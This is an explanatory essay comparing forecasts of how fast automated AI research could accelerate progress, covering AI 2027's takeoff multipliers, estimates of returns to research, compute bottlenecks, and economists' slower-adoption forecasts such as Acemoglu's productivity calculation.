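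Games offer some evidence that good judgement can replace a lot of trial and error. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second while its opponent Stockfish, then one of the best chess programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it was better at picking moves worth examining. Research taste plays a similar part in a laboratory short of chips, where it helps researchers choose which experiments to run. But AlphaZero acquired its judgement from billions of scored positions, and nobody has a comparable collection of experiments.

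### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

AI 2027 relied on differences between researchers rather than on games. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) split the time after the superhuman coder into three steps. They estimated how many years each step would take people without AI's help, with fixed numbers of chips and researchers, and then divided each estimate by the progress multiplier.

| Step | Years of unaided human work (80% interval) | Progress multiplier, start to end |
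|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 15% chance of none, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 |

They estimated the four years in the first row by judgement. They listed several things a superhuman coder might still lack, such as practice in managing research or the ability to learn from little data, and guessed how long each would take to fix. Here they did mention games. Game-playing AI progressed from AlphaGo to EfficientZero, a later system, in about a decade, which they took as a sign that such obstacles last years but not decades.

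The 19 years depend on how the milestone is defined. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median one, counting in doublings of the value of their work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that people would need five years to get from an AI as good as the median researcher to one as good as the best. They put all the relevant research before that point at about ten years' worth, at the 2025 pace. The five years therefore raise the total from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. They assumed that equal steps in ability require equal percentage increases in the total, so a step twice as large means multiplying by 1.5 twice:

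15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

The very wide interval comes from the five-year guess, which the forecasters allowed to range from one year to 25. The same calculation gives 2.3 years if the guess is one year and about 390 if it is 25. The five-year guess is itself based mostly on the four-year guess in the first row. The 95 years come from the same formula, with the final step judged to be one and a half times as large as the previous one. The forecasters think the upper limit of a million years is probably too high.

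To turn 19 years of human work into calendar time, one needs the multiplier. At 25 throughout, the step takes 19 / 25 of a year, or about 9 months. At 250 it takes less than one month. The multiplier climbs from one to the other as the work proceeds, and Kokotajlo and Lifland have it rise by a constant percentage for each unit of work. This gives

time = (years of work / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

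where m₁ and m₂ are the multipliers at the start and end. For the middle step the answer is 0.30 years, or three and a half months, and for the last step it is 0.16 years, or two months. Both match the medians from their simulation. The upper end of the interval for the middle step comes to about six years. One of their tables has 56, probably a slip for 5.6, since another puts the corresponding date in 2034.

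The multipliers come from both surveys and guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which research taste accounted for 3.25. The forecasters had expected a total of 4.

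To get the multiplier of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the case of researchers who work 30 times as fast on the same chips. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work needs more computing power. From this they calculated that speeding everyone up 30 times would speed up research only about sevenfold, though their formula gives nearly eight. They then adjusted for having 30 times as many workers, all as good as the best but too similar to one another, and arrived at 26. An earlier survey of five people at AI companies led to an estimate of 24. A third method, which multiplied a list of separate advantages, gave 417, and they set it aside because it felt too high. To get 250, they multiplied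 25 by 3.25 twice and rounded, since that milestone is two steps above the best researcher. To get 2,000, they multiplied 250 by eight, a number they chose by judgement.

The end multiplier has little effect on the time for the middle step. If it were 100 instead of 250, the step would take five months. The guess about how long AI takes to get from the median researcher to the best one matters much more, and games provide some rough alternatives to it. At the average pace of the 49 years, chess computers would have taken about 16 years to go from 2200 to 2882 points. In Go, AlphaGo first beat a professional in 2015 and reached the top in 2017. The table applies the same formula to these times.

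| Basis for the time from median to best | Years | Human work for the next step | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of AI 2027's range | 1 | 2.3 years | 2 weeks |
| Go | 2 | 5 years | 1 month |
| AI 2027's median | 5 | 19 years | 3½ months |
| Chess | 16 | 150 years | 2 years 4 months |
| High end of AI 2027's range | 25 | 390 years | 6 years |

Using chess instead of Go makes the step 28 times as long. Neither game is a close match, because the forecast holds chips and staff fixed, while programmers in both games were getting better chips and DeepMind spent far more on Go than anyone before it. The chess row also assumes that progress keeps getting harder, but chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year from then until 2020, with no visible change from passing the best human. At 47 points a year, twice the distance from 2200 to 2882 would take 29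 years instead of 150, and dividing the 29 years by the multipliers gives about five months.

Three forecasters from FutureSearch also estimated the middle step. They expected it to take 11.5 years of human work, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected, but a full year of calendar time, which was more. That implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with more than 60 in AI 2027. The two groups evidently disagreed more about how much AI would speed up the research than about how hard the research is.

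In December 2025, when the AI Futures Model replaced this forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying the forecast had relied heavily on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate from.

### Extra compute as steps in human skill

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* starts from a guess that in the first year after AI R&D is fully automated, better software would raise effective compute by six orders of magnitude, equal to about five years of progress at the ordinary rate. It then tries to express that gain in terms of human ability.

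Skill is measured here in standard deviations, which describe how widely people in a profession differ. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, someone three above ranks about 2,700th, and the best person is about five above. Redwood Research estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute could raise an AI's skill by 1.2 standard deviations, while also allowing three times as many copies and 1.25 times the speed.

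Most of the evidence for the 1.2 figure comes from language models. GPT-4 used 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and beat it by between 0.5 and 1.9 standard deviations on five exams. OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview, o1 and o3 each improved by about one standard deviation on programming contests, and o3 used ten times as much compute as o1. Comparisons of brain size with IQ suggest a larger gain of two to six standard deviations.

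Go also suggests a larger gain. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero improved from about the level of the 1,000th best human to somewhat above the best. That is a gain of 1.9 standard deviations for less than three times the computation, or about four for a tenfold increase. Redwood Research gives this little weight, because improvement within one run can look misleadingly fast and Go programs as a whole crossed the human range more slowly. But the choice of rate matters, because six orders of magnitude more computation would add about 7 standard deviations at Redwood Research's rate and 24 at the rate of that run.

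If AI starts slightly below the best human researchers, it would be about 6 standard deviations above them after a year. The company would also go from running 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed to running 20 million at 200 times. To illustrate this ability, Redwood Research imagines choosing the best person from many Earths. Someone 7 standard deviations above the median would be the best in 400,000 Earths, and this AI would be 11 standard deviations above it, probably beyond anything a human brain could reach.

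An alternative version uses rank instead, so that each tenfold increase in compute makes the AI's rank 20 times better. Redwood Research thinks this may describe the top of the human range more accurately but, judging from Go, predicts progress that is too slow above it. Under the ranking rule, going from beating everyone on Earth to beating the best player from a billion Earths would take about seven orders of magnitude more effective compute. The best Go program that could be built today would probably beat that player, with only three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat everyone on Earth.

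Redwood Research estimates that a company's few best researchers are about 3 standard deviations above its median researcher. After a year, the AI in its forecast is therefore twice that distance above the best researchers, which is almost exactly the level of AI 2027's superintelligent AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for reaching that level was three and a half months. Both estimates extrapolate from differences between people to skill well beyond any person's, and Redwood Research warns that further improvement may stop helping much soon after AI passes the best people.

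It also proposes using AI research itself as the reference domain. A company could record how long its AI takes to get from the level of its median researcher to that of its best, and assume that pace continues. If this took one year, during which AI progressed three times as fast as usual, it would count as three ordinary years. Five more ordinary years of progress would then put the AI above the best researcher by 1.7 times the distance between the median and the best, or about 5 standard deviations. The company could do this calculation only once its AI had matched its best researchers, by which time the takeoff would already have begun.

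## Returns to research: estimates from other fields

Every takeoff forecast has to assume how much harder AI research will get as AI improves. Economists have measured this in other fields with an equation that the growth theorist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Most takeoff models, including the Full Takeoff Model, use some version of it:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is again the efficiency of software, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate of efficiency, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software becomes twice as efficient, unless the company adds researchers.

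The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), and each doubling takes

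2^(β − λ)

times as long as the one before. With β = 1 and r = 0.8 that is 2^0.2, so each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With β = 1 and r = 1.4 it is 2^(−0.4), so each takes about 24% less time.

These percentages add up quickly. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, better software alone has recently been doubling the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If the first doubling takes that long and β is 1, the totals are:

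| Improvement in software | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times (5 doublings) | 30 months | 23 months | 14 months |
| 1,024 times (10 doublings) | 91 months | 45 months | 17 months |

With r = 1.4, even infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 months. Software can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that is. The pace also depends on β. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, an r of 1.4 makes each doubling only 13% shorter than the one before.

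The first doubling could well take less than 4.5 months, because automation would greatly enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test, AI used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily output by this figure gives 20 million AI researchers, which they allow could be ten times too high or too low. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert takes no more computing power to run than today's models. The larger workforce would speed up research at first whether r is above or below 1, but r determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

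### From chess engines to the whole economy

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for the American economy and five kinds of software. The simplest method divides the growth rate of output by the growth rate of research. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity rose by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27. They preferred to fit the whole equation to the data, including its random ups and downs, which gave 0.25.

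Erdil and colleagues' best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test proposed changes in public, so Erdil and colleagues could use the number of tests per day to measure research effort. They converted 255 measurements of playing strength into computing efficiency. For each of the other four fields, they had only one average rate of progress, and they measured research effort by counting how many people had published papers. They combined this with a very vague starting assumption about r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5.

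| Field | Progress | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1948–2014 | 1.4% a year | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming research helps at all |
| Stockfish, 2013–2024 | 55% a year | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
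| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges in the last four rows are 90% intervals, and three of them include 1.

SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, have the highest r. Computer vision improved much faster, but its number of researchers also grew much faster. The simple ratios imply that the number of authors grew by almost 90% a year in computer vision and by about 9% in SAT solving. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is shaky. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

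Even for Stockfish, r depends on how one measures progress. Simply dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, about three times the fitted value. The fitted value assumes that doubling the engine's speed adds about 99 Elo points, whereas Grace's figure for chess programs was 30 to 60. The 99-point figure probably suits Stockfish better, since it comes from the project's own tests. But if the gain were 60 points, the same improvement in strength would represent more doublings of efficiency, and r would rise from below 1 to about 1.4.

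The best-known work on the subject is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who found that research had become less productive nearly everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress in farming and drug development also required more and more research. These findings show that β is above zero, but they don't show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, while research effort doubled a little over four times, so r for chips is about 5. For the American economy, Bloom and his co-authors estimated an r of 0.32. AI progress would therefore slow sharply after automation in a forecast that used the economy's r, but explode in one that used the chip industry's.

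Erdil and colleagues doubt the figure for the economy. They couldn't rule out that the measured research effort had no effect on productivity. They also cite critics who found that the results, especially for chips, change with which research is counted. Many kinds of research contribute to a better chip or a better harvest, so anyone making an estimate has to choose which to include.

### The case that AI research is above 1

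Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that r for AI software is probably above 1. They asked what would happen if AI did all the research while hardware stayed fixed. They compared how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. For example, OpenAI found that the computation needed to run an image-recognition system had halved about every 15 months from 2012 to 2017, a rate similar to that for training one. Eth and Davidson concluded that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown.

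They also pointed out that efficiency is the part of progress that is easy to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a useful conversation and giving it a good interface. This progress doesn't show up in the amount of computation needed for a fixed result. Estimates of r that leave out such improvements are too low.

Later that year Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 survey, and Parker Whitfill made new estimates for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of these estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so r was about 1.4 and each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. But the 90% intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. With β = 1, the lowest of these values would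 make each doubling take 54% longer than the last, and the highest would make it take 78% less time.

These estimates aren't very independent of each other. Ho and Whitfill also counted published authors, and Eth and Davidson both co-wrote Chan's paper. Chan's paper acknowledges that if the count of authors leaves out a neighbouring field that contributes ideas and is growing faster, research effort has grown more than the data show, and the true r is lower.

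A more serious problem is that computing power grew enormously during the same years. Some improvements, such as the transformer, help only at large scale, and an estimate that credits them entirely to research will be too high for a world in which the supply of chips stays fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the scale of the available computation. A company that has reached that scale then gains nothing from inventing algorithms ten times better without buying more chips. The paper cites Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models and 1.5 a year at small scale. Researchers may have concentrated on large-scale methods because they expected more chips, in which case they could look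 for other methods if the supply stopped growing.

Another problem is that Ho and Whitfill measured the efficiency of training a model, while the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the efficiency of running one. More efficient training can instead produce a smarter model, which Chan and colleagues assume is worth proportionally more researchers, though they call the assumption questionable. A million mediocre researchers might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would, so a smarter model could be worth more than Chan and colleagues assume. Some of these objections imply a higher r and others a lower one, and there is too little data to show which matter most. The estimates make r > 1 a reasonable central guess, but a forecaster could put a quarter or a third of the probability below 1 without ignoring any evidence.

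### The bet against Amdahl's law

The calculations so far account only for the difficulty of finding ideas and leave out bottlenecks. Computer engineers call the limit that bottlenecks impose Amdahl's law, and critics have described AI 2027's takeoff as a bet against it. If AI fails to speed up 1% of the work in AI research, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. AI 2027's multiplier of 250 therefore requires that such work make up no more than 0.4% of the total, and its multiplier of 2,000 no more than 0.05%.

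The forecast's defenders reply that the critics have misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than the best people at every part of the job, so no remaining human task would slow it down. This answers the objection about the multipliers, but building an AI with no weak spots may take longer than the forecast allows. Anyone who accepts the definition should therefore check whether the forecast underestimates the time needed to reach each milestone.

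The definition also doesn't remove a shortage of chips, and even a very clever AI needs chips to test its ideas. Defenders reply that the best employee may get ten times as much out of a given number of chips as a typical one does. An AI twice as far above the best employee as the best is above the typical one would then get ten times ten, or 100 times, as much out of them as the best employee does. But that figure depends on the size of the gap between employees. Lifland's first estimate of the gap for research taste was 3.7 times instead of ten, and squaring that gives about 14.

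### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists describe this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The usual formula for combining the two into research effort is

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is computing power for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on computing power. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. The table shows how much effort rises when K stays fixed and γ is 0.5:

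| σ | 1,000 times as much labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 330 times | No ceiling |

The first two rows cover the range of σ that Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated for machines and workers in American manufacturing in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021). The Full Takeoff Model's assumption about partly automated work corresponds to a σ of about 0.67, which is also in that range. If AI research were like manufacturing in this respect, unlimited AI labour would make it only two to five times as fast on a fixed stock of chips.

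Manufacturing is a doubtful guide to AI research. A factory worker can't get a thousand parts out of a machine that has time to stamp only one, but a researcher with too few chips can plan experiments more carefully, drop the weaker ideas or try them out on a smaller model. The manufacturing estimates also come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, and nobody has observed a factory with a thousand times as many workers per machine.

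Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected estimates of staff, wages, computing power and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations. They estimated σ from how much more computing power the companies used per employee as it became much cheaper relative to researchers. The result was 2.58, far above the estimates for manufacturing.

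They then tried a second version, in which the relevant input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. These experiments get more expensive as the models grow. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

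The two versions lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, r > 1 is enough for an explosion, even with a limited supply of chips. If σ is below 1, research accelerates indefinitely only if it would have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is exactly 1, an explosion requires r times labour's weight to exceed 1. With γ = 0.5, r would have to be above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

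The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this assumption means that the number of large experiments never changed, and they admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over the years, because an error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect the slope.

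The disagreement is about whether experiments have to grow with the models. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same algorithms also make the largest training runs more powerful, and a company can still run only the same number of experiments at that scale. Learning from smaller experiments does help, and researchers already do it. If they can test an idea at a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. But a fixed advantage speeds up research only once. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. That seems possible, but there is no record from which to estimate how far it could go.

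Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Either would be more informative than another estimate from manufacturing.

Training also takes time, however many researchers a company has. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, but in the example with r = 1.4, the third doubling takes only about 2.6 months. A company could repeatedly improve a finished model instead of training a new one, or use better algorithms to shorten training. Chan and colleagues don't know how much either would help.

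### When people still do part of the work

Research won't be automated all at once, so the feedback loop may start while people still do some of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology in this period: it gets more AI research out of each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters because research tasks are complements in the paper's model (σ is below 1), so the tasks left to people limit progress, as they do in the Full Takeoff Model.

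Hard tasks therefore slow the loop but need not stop it if AI takes them over quickly enough. But the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so it can't show whether the loop would continue if chips were scarce.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists with affiliations that include METR, Stanford and MIT, tried to measure the feedback loop as it works today. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

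returns to research × research effort gained from better AI × better AI gained from better algorithms > 1

To estimate the first quantity, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the first quantity is 1. They count chips as well as people in research effort, so this isn't quite the r of the earlier estimates. For the third quantity, they use Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, on which each doubling of training computation adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same, which makes the third quantity about 6.5.

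The second must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart.

To see whether AI comes close to this, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speedup, which works out to a compounding 9% for each of the 16 points. A 1% improvement in algorithms therefore leads to less than 0.6% more research effort, so the loop dies out unless something else keeps it going.

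Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Lifland and his co-authors later estimated a multiplier of 1.7, which would lower the gain to about 3% per point. Anthropic's staff later reported a twelvefold productivity gain to METR. That is roughly what the threshold would require over 16 points, but their model was newer and probably scored higher.

The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve and use one. The table shows the results of their formula with the other estimates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

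| Algorithms improve each year by | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the paper) | Initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of AI development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of AI development | 2.1 | 7% |

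With the last estimate, the reported gain of 9% a point is already enough, which reverses the conclusion. With the first estimate, the threshold is out of reach for the foreseeable future. The same method of dividing growth rates gave three times the fitted value for Stockfish, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that it works reasonably well when progress has been steady.

They also suggest a way to estimate the second quantity from company budgets. By their reading of an older study, an extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If a company spends its money well, each extra point should produce a gain in research equal to that percentage times the share of its research budget spent on running AI. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be about half if the percentage is 30%, and even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough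 if it is 15%. No AI company has published this share, but it is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, who cite the paper, agree that AI hasn't reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. That is plausible, because the gain per point has been rising. A better coding agent now helps research much more than a better chatbot did in 2020. But nobody has measured the gain between two successive models, which the formula requires. An average over 16 points could hide a recent gain already above 15%.

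If the loop crosses the threshold, it may not stay above it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that improves algorithms to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes that use equal amounts of computation, only one of which AI can improve. Even if that process eventually needed no computation, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. AI research could speed up dramatically for a while and then slow down until AI learns to improve the other process.

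Their calibration also leaves out revenue. Better AI earns more, which pays for more chips, data and experiments, and these help produce the next model. Including this loop would lower the threshold. They left it out partly because it works more slowly, since customers must first find a use for each new model and pay for it.

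## Economic forecasts built on slow adoption

Several economists and computer scientists base their forecasts on how soon firms will find AI worth paying for and how long they will take to reorganise their work around it, rather than on laboratory research. They draw on cost studies, office experiments and the history of steam and electricity, and they expect far smaller or slower effects than the takeoff forecasters do.

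### Acemoglu's four numbers

Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If tasks that make up 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources. He therefore needs only the share of the economy that AI affects and the average saving on the tasks in that share. He builds these from four numbers:

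productivity gain = tasks exposed to AI × share worth automating × labour saved × labour's share of costs

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is 0.66% over ten years. A draft from April 2024 assumed a slightly larger saving and got 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) points out how small this is. The blogger would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points every year plausible.

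The 19.9% comes from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They went through a list of the tasks in American occupations and judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes without making the result worse. Acemoglu weighted the exposed tasks by their economic value.

The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues worked out where computer vision would be cheaper than people. In one example, a bakery's five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera system could save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The paper estimated that, at the prices of the time, automation would save firms money on only 23% of exposed visual tasks, measured by the wages paid for them.

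Acemoglu applied the 23% to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming, in his ten-year forecast. This is the most doubtful step in the calculation, because computer vision is a poor guide to those other tasks. The bakery has to buy cameras and pay someone to adapt the system to its own ingredients, while an office can subscribe to the same chatbot as everyone else. The right share still isn't necessarily close to 100%, since connecting that chatbot to a company's records and procedures may be expensive.

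The 27% is the average of two results. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those with ChatGPT took 40% less time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant helped customer-support agents resolve 14% more problems an hour. Both studies used AI that is now several generations old. The calculation includes the last factor because wages make up only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks.

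Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is probably too high, because the early studies covered tasks in which success is easy to recognise. He expects smaller savings on tasks where a good decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success for an AI to learn from. In the draft, adjusting for this lowered the estimated gain to 0.55%.

He also left out AI's effect on scientific discovery, because he doubted that it would be large within ten years. This omission separates him from the takeoff forecasters more than any of the four numbers does. His formula describes one round of cost-cutting, with no feedback loop. Even if AI affected every task in the economy and saved 27% of the labour on each, the formula would give a productivity gain of 14%, after which growth would return to normal.

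### From written code to finished software

A newer measurement of the labour saving comes from a study of programming, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day, and the study checked what happens to the extra code. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and used records of when each one adopted AI tools. They compared each developer with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

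| Stage of production | Output after adopting all the AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as much |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to later stages of the work, where people still review the code and manage the releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. If the two have equal weight, even unlimited AI output alone would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

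These results can replace the 27% in Acemoglu's formula. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits in the same time spends 64% less time on each. With 1.3 times as many releases, the time saved per release is 23%.

| Inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66% |
| Labour saving of 23% (releases) | 0.57% |
| Labour saving of 64% (commits) | 1.6% |
| Acemoglu's saving, but every exposed task is worth automating | 2.9% |
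| Labour saving of 64%, and every exposed task is worth automating | 6.8% |

The same study therefore more than doubles the estimate or lowers it slightly, depending on which stage one measures. Releases are a better guide to today's GDP than commits, because customers don't pay for commits. The last row works out at almost 0.7% a year, close to the figure called plausible on Marginal Revolution, but it requires firms to automate every exposed task and save as much labour on each as developers save on a commit.

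Programming is also the field where AI is most advanced, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. Their data leave out software that companies write for their own use, so they may miss some of the benefit. The effect on releases is also growing. Autocomplete tools raised them by 10%, and the agents that followed brought the total increase to 30%.

A release still isn't worth much unless people use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that developers had generally been adding more new apps since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

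### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of delay throughout the economy. They predict that AI will take decades to transform work and society. They call this the median outcome and give no probabilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

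They separate the invention of a method, its application in products, and its diffusion through the economy. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an application. Individuals who make simple apps with that editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes when organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

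Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention does little to speed up the others. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that people, organisations and institutions change slowly. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish learning to use a new tool, which is slow but predictable, from changes that require many parties to act together, which may not happen for decades, however large the benefit. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology.

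This makes their forecast unusually hard to challenge with news about AI models. They predict slow effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, and they were puzzled when people came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5. They pointed instead to ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which hardly anyone was using nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This is a fair example of a capability going largely unused until the product improved, but it also shows that a small change to a product can quickly increase use.

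Economic forecasts that expect slow adoption rely mainly on the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft that powered every machine. Replacing that engine with an electric motor brought the owner little benefit. As Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, the owner had to put a motor on each machine and then rearrange the whole building, since the machines no longer had to stand along the shaft. The transformation happened about fifty years after the invention.

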